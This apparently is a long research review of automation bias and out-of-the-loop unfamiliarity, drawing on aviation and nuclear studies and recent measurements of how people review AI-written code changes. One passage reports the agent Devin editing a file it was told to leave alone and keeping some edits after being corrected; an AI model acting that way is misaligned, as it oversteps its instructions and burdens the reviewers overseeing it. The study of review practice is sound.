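In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or also took on later stages. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

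The experiments measured different things in different units, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. A tau of +1 means that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it got worse with every step. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to work by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness. Wickens calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

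The trade-off seemed sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Six experiments tested this change, and their average was +0.68 for routine performance. Only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, where the average was −0.90. If that pattern held generally, an AI tool that only pointed programmers to relevant code would leave them in a much better position than one that decided how to change it.

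The method also limits the main finding. Ranks show the direction of an effect but not its size, so these averages don't show how much worse a person will do. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students who had known the system for hours at most.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effect among professionals. Licensed nuclear power crews carried out realistic procedures in a full control room simulator, supported by a computerised system at several degrees of automation. If the lumberjack effect applied, more automation should have lowered the crews' workload and awareness and made them worse at handling a failure. Instead, their awareness rose with automation, and neither workload nor performance during failures changed as predicted. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be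 cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Three of the four researchers behind the 2014 analysis helped write a reply in the same issue of the journal. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues made five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). The most important is that a valve in the simulated plant stuck open while the computerised system that guided the crew kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails or gives wrong advice. A crew with a working system might well handle a broken valve better.

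Another objection was that the awareness test asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, so a high score might reflect good training more than awareness of the current state. The study also had only eight crews and did not measure routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off. And in their own ratings, the crews did report more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, as predicted.

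The objection about the valve convincingly defends the lumberjack effect, but it narrows the claim to failures of the automation itself. Many real emergencies begin with a broken part instead, and for those the study found no sign that more automation harms the crew. The crews' ratings are weaker evidence, because people can feel out of touch and still perform well. Eight crews are too few to show that an effect is absent, though a small sample doesn't explain why measured awareness went up. Wickens and colleagues conclude that whether the effect applies to complex systems in real workplaces is still an open question.

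Code review resembles the studies on both sides of this dispute. Reviewers are trained professionals, like the nuclear crews, but a faulty AI-written change is an automation failure, like those in the laboratory experiments.

### Which flying skills fade?

None of these experiments lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's claim about skill. Airline pilots provide a better test, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend years supervising automation.

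Researchers already knew that some flying skills last longer than others. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps they had completed, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

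Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether years of automated flying have a similar effect on pilots who never stopped working. They tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator of the same aircraft.

The pilots had lost little of their skill at flying by hand, although only two of them said they even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows a pilot which control movements to make) off. Without either aid, they went off course on one of 48 assignments while arriving at the airport and strayed from their altitude on five. With the autopilot on, the figures were zero and one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

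The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight computer and asked them to find their way with older radio beacons, which all 16 had trained on but none still practised with. Fifteen still knew how to tune the beacon correctly, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and only one completed the exercise without a navigation error.

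The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three failures. In 47 of 48 cases the pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but they had more trouble acting on it. When one altimeter gave false readings, five pilots never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit. All five left their assigned altitude, as did seven who did check. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

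So the three parts of out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity can occur separately. These pilots detected failures well and could still handle the controls, but many struggled to work out what was wrong and what to do about it. Reviewing code depends almost entirely on this ability to diagnose problems and decide how to respond.

An experimenter asked the pilots every couple of minutes, except during the instrument failures, whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds wandered 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they just let it run.

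The evidence for this is thin, though it would be encouraging if true, because it would mean that attentive supervision is a kind of practice. With 16 pilots, a few individuals can produce a large correlation, and a pilot whose mind wanders may make more errors that day without having lost any skill. The researchers also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they inferred the decline from the training the pilots remembered. The 1971 study, which did test people before and after, makes that inference more credible.

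### Relying on an answer and being able to judge it

Automation bias concerns how much a person relies on an automated output, while out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity concerns how well they can judge it. Suppose someone hides the green ticks and the AI review from Owen, tells him that nobody has checked the invoice change, and gives him an hour to read it. He should now find the fault if his problem was automation bias, because he knew enough to find it and had only failed to look. If the problem was unfamiliarity, he may read all 240 lines carefully and still approve them.

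Wickens instead places automation bias inside the out-of-the-loop syndrome, as one way people stop perceiving what is going on. This is reasonable in a cockpit, where a pilot who follows a recommendation without looking at the gauges will miss the same things as one who has stopped looking at them. Grouping them is less useful for explaining why someone approved a faulty change, because the two causes call for different remedies. A reviewer who relied too much on the ticks needs a reason to check, while one who doesn't know the code needs practice with it or a better account of what the agent did and why.

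There is some evidence that giving people better information about an automated system helps. Wickens counts 15 studies of "automation transparency", which means showing people how a system works, how sure it is, or what data it used. Transparency reduced the harm from automation failures in 12 of them and increased it in none. These results don't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, though, because showing the raw data also makes checking easier for someone who already understands the system.

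Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity and automation bias can each lead to the other. A reviewer who cannot judge a change has little to rely on except the tests and the AI's verdict. If he habitually accepts that verdict, he gets less of the practice he needs to judge the next change.

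## What do review records show about approvals of AI-written changes?

If reviewers check less, because they rely on a tool or no longer know the code well, they will probably also write fewer comments. Code-hosting platforms log each comment, approval and refusal with its time, but they do not log reading. Researchers have used these logs to study millions of pull requests. The share of AI-written changes that people reviewed ranges from one in six to nearly all, mostly because the studies count different things as a review.

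### Code review before AI agents

Peter Rigby and Christian Bird compared review practices across software projects in 2013. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), they found that reviews tended to involve few reviewers, a short discussion and a quick approval, with little in-depth criticism. In another 2013 study, Alberto Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change, according to Bodkin and colleagues.

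*What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) describes a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which understanding the reason for a change was still one of the three main problems, along with the size of changes and getting feedback in time. Only 26% of the developers said they always wrote a detailed description of their code for the reviewer.

Even so, review seems to have been worth doing. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Shane McIntosh and colleagues of three open-source projects (Qt, VTK and ITK) as finding that greater participation in review predicted fewer defects after release. This is a correlation, and the parts of a project that attract more reviewers may differ in other ways, but it is a good reason to treat falling participation as a warning.

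Researchers also account for the size of a change, because comparing raw comment counts could mislead if AI-written changes are longer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 case study of code review at Google for the point that larger changes attract more attention from reviewers.

Some of the new studies include data from before coding agents were common, so they have their own baselines. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people originally reviewed 89% of pull requests. They commented on 39% and approved another 50% without comment. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, people reviewed about 77% of merged changes in early 2024, excluding a few accounts with very high output. Their figures imply that each reviewed change received an average of about 1.4 comments on its code.

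Silent approval was therefore normal when people wrote nearly all the code. AI can only explain what has changed since.

### One company's records

He et al. followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses, using 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal to use AI to double the pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

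Over the study, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, overtaking human review within months of the announcement. Substantive reviews, in which a person commented, fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%. Among the pull requests that people reviewed, the share with comments fell from about 44% to about 31%.

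The percentages hide how much the total grew. The company handled 3.1 times as many pull requests at the end as in early 2025, so for every 100 it used to handle, it now handled 310. Applying the percentages to those totals gives roughly these numbers:

| What people did | Out of 100 pull requests before | Out of 310 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved silently | 50 | 146 |
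| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of reviewers also grew by half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Comments covered a much smaller share of the company's new code, and the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew ninefold.

Some of those 99 changes went unreviewed because, late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. These changes never reached a person, so nobody could have approved them nominally. Any nominal approvals at this company are more likely to be among the 146 silent ones, along with approvals from reviewers who read the change carefully and found nothing wrong.

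The records also show that the company's overall times from first commit to merge recovered because fewer changes received a substantive review, not because people completed those reviews faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a substantive review took more than about 63 hours to merge. That figure rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

Meta had a similar problem. According to Houck, the amount of code in each change that people merged there rose by 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases would mean about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes that reviewers looked at within 24 hours was falling.

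### Changes by the same author in the same month

Comparing a company's early months with its later ones cannot isolate the effect of AI authorship, because much else changed in between. He et al. therefore also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, with and without the company's AI label, and adjusted for size.

After the June 2025 announcement, AI-written changes were about as likely as other changes to get a human review (the estimated difference was 0.2 percentage points). They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, but they did not go through more rounds of review.

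If reviewers relaxed on learning that an AI had written a change, these results should have gone the other way. Human review became rarer at this company for AI-written and other changes alike. That counts against the simplest version of automation bias, in which people approve a change because a machine wrote it. The results are still compatible with the version in Owen's story, where the reviewer relies on green ticks and a clean AI review, because a change written by hand can have those too.

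The extra comments and time are weak evidence of closer scrutiny. A pull request that waits overnight for a reply adds hours to the recorded review time even though no one is reading it. Some of the extra comments may have been instructions to an agent to fix something, which developers often give in the same thread. By the end, only about a tenth of pull requests lacked the AI label, so those may have been unusual in ways other than size.

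### Did more faults get through?

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. Reverts per developer at the company rose by a factor of 1.4, but total pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, so the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. That share should have risen if reviewers had started letting through many more faults.

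This is mildly reassuring because it rules out an obvious collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim little more than that. But the measure counts pull requests that are themselves reverts and doesn't track whether each AI-written change was later undone. The share of reverts also fell here even though their number rose, because the number of other pull requests grew faster.

The bookshop's revert rate may change little even if Owen stops reading the code. The shop gets 20 seriously faulty changes a year. If Owen catches half of them, ten reach customers, and if he stops reading altogether, all 20 do. Suppose that within a few months the shop notices and reverts one in five of the faulty changes that reach customers. Its reverts of faulty changes would then rise from two to four a year, an increase it could easily miss among the reverts it makes for other reasons. The invoice leak might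 not be among those reverted, because the feature works for honest customers.

The researchers also checked whether developers later had to fix their AI-written changes. Within a week of merging one, a developer was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after merging another change. But the developer was also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so people who used AI heavily may have just been busier. The check would miss bugs that a colleague fixed or that were found after the first week.

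A more direct method is to trace known bugs back to the changes that introduced them. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged AI-written pull requests with 2,275 human-written ones from popular Python projects. They searched project histories for changes whose descriptions contained words such as "bug" or "fix", then used an algorithm to identify the earlier change that had introduced each problem. The AI-written pull requests were about as likely as the human-written ones to have introduced a bug, or slightly less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

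This study avoids the main weakness of the revert rate, but the work in its two groups may not have been equally risky. Developers in these projects had agents do a lot of documentation, testing and routine updates to software components, where mistakes often do less damage. The method also finds only bugs that somebody had fixed by the time the researchers finished collecting data in November 2025, so a change with an undiscovered leak would count as clean.

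Figures from Meta also compare unlike changes. Houck describes RADAR, a Meta system that combines several automated checks, including review by a language model, and handles changes that Meta classes as low to medium risk. It had landed more than 331,000 of them. These changes were reverted at about a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But Meta chose them because they were unlikely to cause trouble, so the lower rates suggest that it chose well. They don't show how many faults a human reviewer would have caught in the same changes.

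### Human participation in open-source projects

The company's records cover one employer that was unusually keen on AI. Open-source projects publish their pull requests, so researchers can compare thousands of them. Many researchers use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Devin.

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests from the AIDev dataset, all from projects that at least 100 GitHub users had starred (a form of bookmarking). Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among the 12,975 that did, 59% had comments only from AI agents, 10% only from people, and 31% from both. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 40%, but its counts yield 31%.) People therefore visibly took part in reviewing 5,350 of the 33,596 pull requests, or 16%.

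Some projects leave few comments on anybody's work, so the 16% alone is not proof of widespread neglect. The researchers therefore narrowed the comparison to projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests in their data. In those projects, people took part in 30.1% of the 9,616 AI-written pull requests and 30.8% of the 5,574 human-written ones. The 16% is low mainly because of the other projects, where, by subtraction, people took part in only about 10% of the 23,980 AI-written pull requests.

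Even these percentages depend on how Duma and colleagues defined a review. They treated every pull request without comments as unreviewed because, they explain, they couldn't tell a silent approval from no review in their data. As a result, a reviewer who types "LGTM" (short for "looks good to me") counts as having given a human review, but one who reads every line and approves without commenting does not.

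According to the company's records, people there originally reviewed 89% of pull requests and commented on 39%. The rule that Duma and colleagues used would have counted 61% of those pull requests as having no human participation, although people had left only 11% unreviewed.

People participated at nearly equal rates, but they also wrote different kinds of comments. On AI-written pull requests, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. An instruction to fix a test counts as human participation whether the person read the code carefully or just noticed the red cross beside the test's name.

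### Why the other counts disagree

Three more studies measured how often people reviewed AI-written changes in open-source projects. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) also used AIDev and added human-written pull requests from the same projects and period. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full histories of 2,860 projects, with more than 2.5 million pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 repositories belonging to organisations that develop AI.

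The table shows these results alongside those of Duma and colleagues and the comment counts from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues. "Merged" means the count excludes pull requests the project rejected.

| Study | Number of AI-written changes | Number of human-written changes | What the study counted | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, shared projects | 9,616 | 5,574 | Any comment by a person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
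| Gao and colleagues, opened from a person's account | 19,263 merged | 140,042 merged | Review or comment by anyone but the account holder and AI bots | 21.0% | 80.2% |
| Gao and colleagues, opened from a bot's account | 4,751 merged | 140,042 merged | The same | 98.3% | 80.2% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, including the author | Average over up to 2,860 projects | The same | Any person took part | 65.5% | 69.5% |
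| Agarwal and colleagues, excluding the author | Average over up to 2,860 projects | The same | A person other than the author took part | 25.4% | 48.0% |
| Bodkin and colleagues, June 2026 | 9,697 merged | 33,535 merged, no AI use detected | Formal review by another person | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 2,275 merged | 2,275 merged | Average number of comments | 2.24 | 1.54 |

#### Whose account opened the pull request?

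In the two rows from Gao and colleagues, people other than the account holder gave feedback on nearly all the changes that agents submitted from their own accounts, but on only a fifth of the changes that people submitted with agents' help in writing them. These results seem to conflict.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the study classifies the developer directing the agent. If Ruth's agent opens a pull request under its own name, her comments count as outside feedback. If the same code is submitted under her name, her comments don't count, because she is now the author. She knows the code equally well and wants it merged just as much in both cases.

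This may also explain some differences between products. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that changes by Devin, which opens pull requests from its own account, attracted more comments than human-written ones, while changes by Codex attracted fewer. Some of the comments on Devin's changes may be users telling it what to do next, although Codex may also have had easier tasks. An average over all "AI-written changes" depends heavily on which agents are in the sample.

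Agarwal and colleagues show that the same ambiguity about who counts as the author can reverse the comparison between AI-written and human-written changes. In an average project, the developer who invoked the agent was the only person in the discussion for 40.1% of AI-written changes, while the author was the only person for 21.5% of human-written ones. If that developer counts as the author, someone independent took part in 25.4% of AI-written changes and 48.0% of human-written ones. If the agent counts as the author and the developer as an independent reviewer, the figure for AI-written changes rises to 65.5%, above the human one.

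Both interpretations are defensible, as the researchers say, but they suit different purposes. Ruth cannot be the second person for separation of duties, but her review has some value for finding faults because she didn't write the code.

Projects normally look harder at code from newcomers, meaning people with no earlier code in the project. Gao and colleagues found this pattern for purely human-written changes, but 87% of the merged AI-assisted changes from newcomers got no outside feedback. Projects merged these changes after an average of about four hours, compared with nearly four days for human-written changes from similar newcomers. The researchers suggest that the AI-assisted changes may have been easy tasks. They also did not link different usernames belonging to one person, so some apparent newcomers may have been established developers using another name.

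#### When did the researchers look?

Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the AI-written changes that projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By February 2026 this share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human-written changes, which held steady at about 14%. AIDev dates from 2025, so the studies based on it probably cover many projects when their review of AI-written changes was most lax.

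The improvement is less impressive than it looks because a change counts as reviewed even if the only person in the discussion was the developer who ran the agent. The researchers conclude that most of the improvement came from more changes getting some human attention, and little from more people joining the discussions.

People also seem to have chosen which AI-written changes to review. In projects that merged some changes without review, people left 69% of AI-written changes to tests unreviewed, but only 25% of AI-written bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates varied much less, from 8% to 14%. This looks like a judgement about risk, though leaving tests unreviewed is questionable when reviewers rely on passing tests to judge everything else. In the invoice change, for example, the agent's tests had the same gap as its code.

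Over roughly the same months, human review at the company studied by He and colleagues moved in the opposite direction. This may be because people there had much more code to review. By the end of the period, AI wrote about 90% of the company's changes. In the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, they could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026, though that is a minimum because many tools leave no mark. Still, a project can give an occasional AI-written change its usual review more easily than a company can review three times its former output.

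#### Which projects count most?

Bodkin and colleagues found that in June 2026, people reviewed 71.2% of AI-written changes and 78.8% of other changes. These percentages pool changes from all projects, so the projects that merge the most have the most influence. When the researchers instead weighted each project by its number of regular contributors, the two rates were almost identical, at 78.1% and 78.2%. The gap therefore seems to come from projects that merge many changes per regular contributor.

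Review was much rarer for the most prolific accounts. The researchers set aside 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They call these accounts fleet operators because they use automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 5% to 15%. In projects active throughout the study, the reviewed share fell much less, to 44%, so much of the overall drop came from projects that were new or had recently become busy.

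The definition of a fleet operator depends only on volume, and the researchers did not check what these accounts submitted. Some of the changes may have been routine updates that nobody needed to read. Still, these accounts are a better place to start looking for a decline in human review than the average developer.

#### Comments per line or comments per change?

Another result from Bodkin and colleagues suggests that reviewers are paying less attention even when they do review. In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.44 for AI-written changes and 1.82 for changes with no detected AI use, some of which AI had probably helped to write.

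Changes also got longer. The average reviewed change had about 370 lines in early 2024, while in June 2026 it had about 770 if AI-written and 600 otherwise. Multiplying comments per line by lines per change gives about 1.4 comments per reviewed change in 2024 and 1.1 in 2026, with hardly any difference between AI-written changes and the rest. Comments per change therefore fell by about a quarter, while comments per line fell by more than half.

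Which measure is better depends on what the extra lines contain. A reviewer can reasonably skim lines that are repetitive or come from another program, so the count per change is fairer for those. But if the extra lines are ordinary code that could hide a fault, a reviewer who writes the same number of comments on twice as much code has probably examined each line less closely. The counts include generated files, so the true level of scrutiny probably lies between what the two measures suggest.

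In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' matched sample, AI-written changes had more comments on average, but the median was one comment for both groups. A few AI-written changes with very long discussions, up to 90 comments, raised the average. The figures also appear to include bot comments, so they are a poor guide to how much people commented.

### What the logs leave out

None of these studies could measure silent reading or anything that happened before the pull request was opened. Ruth might read all nine files on her own computer, try the new feature, and ask the agent for revisions twice before she submits anything. She might also delete a hopeless attempt, which is one of the most effective kinds of review but leaves no record in the project's history. Colleagues may also discuss a change in a meeting or a chat. A pull request that looks unreviewed may therefore have had more scrutiny than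 one with a dozen comments.

Refusals are slightly better evidence than comments, because they show somebody using the power to stop a change. In the data from Gao and colleagues, 45% of the closed pull requests from bot accounts were never merged, compared with 17% of the human-written ones, so people were clearly not accepting everything that agents sent them. But the figure was only 19% for AI-assisted changes submitted from people's accounts, perhaps because those people had already thrown out the worst.

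A rejection doesn't always mean that a reviewer found a fault in the code. In a study cited by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, Peralta and colleagues read 717 AI-written pull requests by hand and found that only 35.7% of the rejected ones had failed because the agent did the task incorrectly. Projects reject working code for many other reasons, such as when someone else has already solved the problem or the maintainers don't want the feature.

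Even a complete list of caught faults would not be enough to calculate a detection rate, which also requires the number of faults that reviewers missed. The bookshop's log would contain the faults Owen stopped and, eventually, those that customers or colleagues discovered, but not the faults that nobody noticed. To calculate the rate, someone has to know which changes are faulty before the reviewer sees them, for instance by planting the faults.

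The open-source project instructor illustrates why approvals with little discussion are hard to interpret. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe an early pull request there in which the agent Devin altered a file it should have left alone. The reviewer told it, "Don't edit this file at all", and when the next version still contained some of the edits, told it to undo them. The project merged the change only after several rounds of such corrections. Later the same reviewer approved another of Devin's changes with very little discussion, after it had passed 13 of its 15 automated checks. Devin may have improved, the task may have been easier, or the reviewer may have come to trust Devin and looked less closely, and the log would be the same in each case.

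## Do reviewers trust AI-written code or AI reviews too much?

Owen could have approved the invoice change because he trusted the agent that wrote it, the AI reviewer that raised no further issues, or the tests that passed. Any of these could be automation bias, but they predict different things.

If reviewers favour AI as an author, they are likely to accept the same code more readily when they believe an AI wrote it. If they defer to an AI reviewer, they are likely to miss more of the faults that its review leaves out and repeat more of its mistaken criticisms, whoever wrote the code. If they rely on tests, they are likely to read less closely once the tests pass and miss faults that no test covers.

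Researchers have mostly tested whether people favour AI authors, and have found little sign of it.

### The same code under a different label

In the simplest experiments, everyone sees the same code and only the label naming its author changes. Yu Huang and colleagues ran one in 2020, before today's coding agents existed. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 students decided whether to accept pull requests labelled as written by a man, a woman or a machine, and accepted slightly fewer of those with the machine label. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (Alebachew and Brown, 2024) adds that participants admitted this bias and defended it by calling machine-written code "too complex and less understandable", although a person had written the code they saw.

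The supposed machine was an automated bug-fixing program, which the students may have had good reason to doubt. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, tested 1,026 engineers' attitudes to newer tools. On average, engineers who believed a colleague had used AI rated that colleague's competence 9% lower for identical code. The penalty was larger when the colleague was a woman or an older worker.

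In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) report that reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves marked an AI user down by 0.46 standard deviations. Reviewers who had adopted AI, about 41% of the total, marked the AI user down by only 0.02.

Butler and colleagues then ran their own experiment at Microsoft. In autumn 2025, 447 engineers, 98% of whom used AI to write code, each reviewed the same four snippets. The researchers randomly varied whether the code's author appeared to be a junior or a principal engineer, and whether the description of the change disclosed that AI had helped write the code.

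The senior title raised ratings of the author's competence by 0.18 standard deviations and ratings of the code by 0.15. The AI disclosure changed the competence rating by −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06).

These results count against simple favouritism towards AI because the AI label either lowered people's opinions or left them unchanged. The Microsoft engineers used AI constantly, so they should have been the most likely to favour it, yet any advantage they gave it was probably no more than a third of the advantage they gave to seniority. The seniority result also shows that the experiment could detect deference to a label.

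However, the disclosure may have been easy to miss, because it was one sentence at the end of a short description. The researchers did not check whether each engineer noticed it, but at least some did, since 12% of reviews with written feedback mentioned AI when the disclosure was present, compared with 3% when it was absent. The disclosure also described a human author who had used AI as a tool, and engineers might react differently to a change that an agent wrote from start to finish.

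### Rating code and finding its faults

A rating doesn't show whether a reviewer found any defects. Owen could miss the leak in the invoice code and still rate the code as good because it is readable, or as poor because he dislikes the variable names. A rating of the author's competence is even weaker evidence of what the reviewer found.

Three of the four Microsoft snippets contained two to four planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues analysed the ratings and the number of comments, not which bugs the engineers found. Comments were optional at first, but some engineers left none even on snippets with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one. Neither the AI disclosure nor the senior title affected the number of comments.

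A 2026 experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closer to measuring detection. As Rahman and colleagues describe it, 385 developers saw a proposed code revision, labelled as the work of a human or an AI, and decided whether to accept it. Some of the revisions were wrong. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex.

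This is the best evidence so far that people don't approve faulty code just because an AI wrote it. The complexity result suggests a different problem, which is that people accept code they couldn't understand. But a single revision is much simpler than a pull request like Owen's, which has nine files, a written description, test results and an AI review.

No published experiment appears to have put the same faults in whole pull requests, presented the pull requests as human or AI work, and compared how often reviewers found the faults. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how people review AI-written pull requests, lists automation bias, fatigue and skill development among the questions for future controlled studies. For now, the label experiments agree with the records of He and colleagues, in which an author's AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as the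 same author's other changes.

### Where people look when they know an AI wrote the code

Reviewers who trusted AI authors would presumably spend less time reviewing AI-written code. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners while they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Each segment of code was labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI, for some participants but not for others. People had written all the original code before October 2021.

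The label made participants spend longer looking at the code. They spent about five extra seconds on a six-line segment that took 15 seconds on average, and about 15 extra seconds (60% more) on a more complex segment of 25 lines. The label made little difference on very short and simple segments.

The distance participants' eyes jumped between resting points did not change. The researchers treat short jumps as a sign of detailed reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. This is debatable, because someone who reads a passage twice with equally short jumps has arguably reviewed it more thoroughly than someone who reads it once.

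The extra time may have come from the label itself rather than from suspicion. The label stood out on the screen and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. A plain "AI-generated" tag would give reviewers no prompt to check the code against.

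Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the files realistic, but did not measure how many the participants found. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, so the extra seconds may have helped participants find more of the faults.

There is some direct evidence that people fix AI-written code better when they know an AI wrote it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, asked 28 people from a university, mostly students, to check and repair faulty Java code that GitHub Copilot had written. The half who were told where the code came from searched more, did better and reported a higher mental workload. The others often did not realise that an AI had written the code.

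However, the participants were asked to repair the code, so they had more reason to expect errors than a reviewer working through a queue of mostly sound changes. The study also compared people who knew an AI had written the code with people who knew nothing about the author. No participants were told that a human had written it.

The label may also lose its effect with use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that people may stop noticing the label when nearly every change carries it. The company that He and colleagues studied was close to that point by the end of the study, whereas participants in these experiments saw the label for only an hour or two.

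### Starting from an AI's review

An AI review lists problems in particular places in the code, which gives the reviewer something more specific to rely on than a label. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how such a list affects a human review.

The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, such as a to-do list and a number converter. Most of the problems made the code harder to maintain, and roughly a quarter to a third made it behave wrongly. Twenty-nine developers, with a median of ten years' programming experience, completed 72 reviews. They started a third of the reviews from nothing and another third from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, add to or delete. For the remaining third, they started from a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers had written but presented as an AI's work.

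| Result | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who received GPT-4's reviews finished with 50% of the planted problems, the same share as developers who started without a review, even though GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the problems on average.

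By a rough calculation, developers who had GPT-4's review added little to it. Of every 100 planted problems, GPT-4 supplied 42 and missed 58. Developers working alone found about half of the planted problems. If those with the review had also found half of the 58 that GPT-4 missed, they would have reported 71 in total. They actually reported about 50, which implies that they found only eight of the 58, or about one in seven.

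The true effect may be smaller. The calculation mixes an average with a median, and GPT-4 probably missed some of the problems that people also find difficult. Some developers may also have deleted correct points from GPT-4's review. Still, the AI review seems to have narrowed developers' search. Those who had one mostly commented near the lines it had flagged, while developers without one commented on more lines in total, and different people commented on different places.

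Three developers reviewed the Java number converter without help, and together they reported eight problems in places that only one of them mentioned. Three others who started from GPT-4's review reported only three such problems. A rule that requires a second reviewer is less useful if Ruth and Owen both start from the same AI review, because Owen is less likely to look where Ruth didn't.

The developers relied on the AI reviews but took longer on average with them than without them, though the difference was not statistically significant. They had to read each point and check it against the code, so they weren't simply leaving the review to the AI. They also had no second task to distract them, unlike participants in the flight simulator experiments where complacency appeared. "Anchoring", or staying too close to the first answer one sees, may describe their behaviour better than complacency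 does.

Anchoring can happen without AI. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in files that appeared earlier in a change. In another, by Spadini and colleagues, existing comments helped reviewers find kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. Tufano and colleagues had no group that received the same incomplete review from a named colleague, so their experiment can't show that people defer to an AI in particular.

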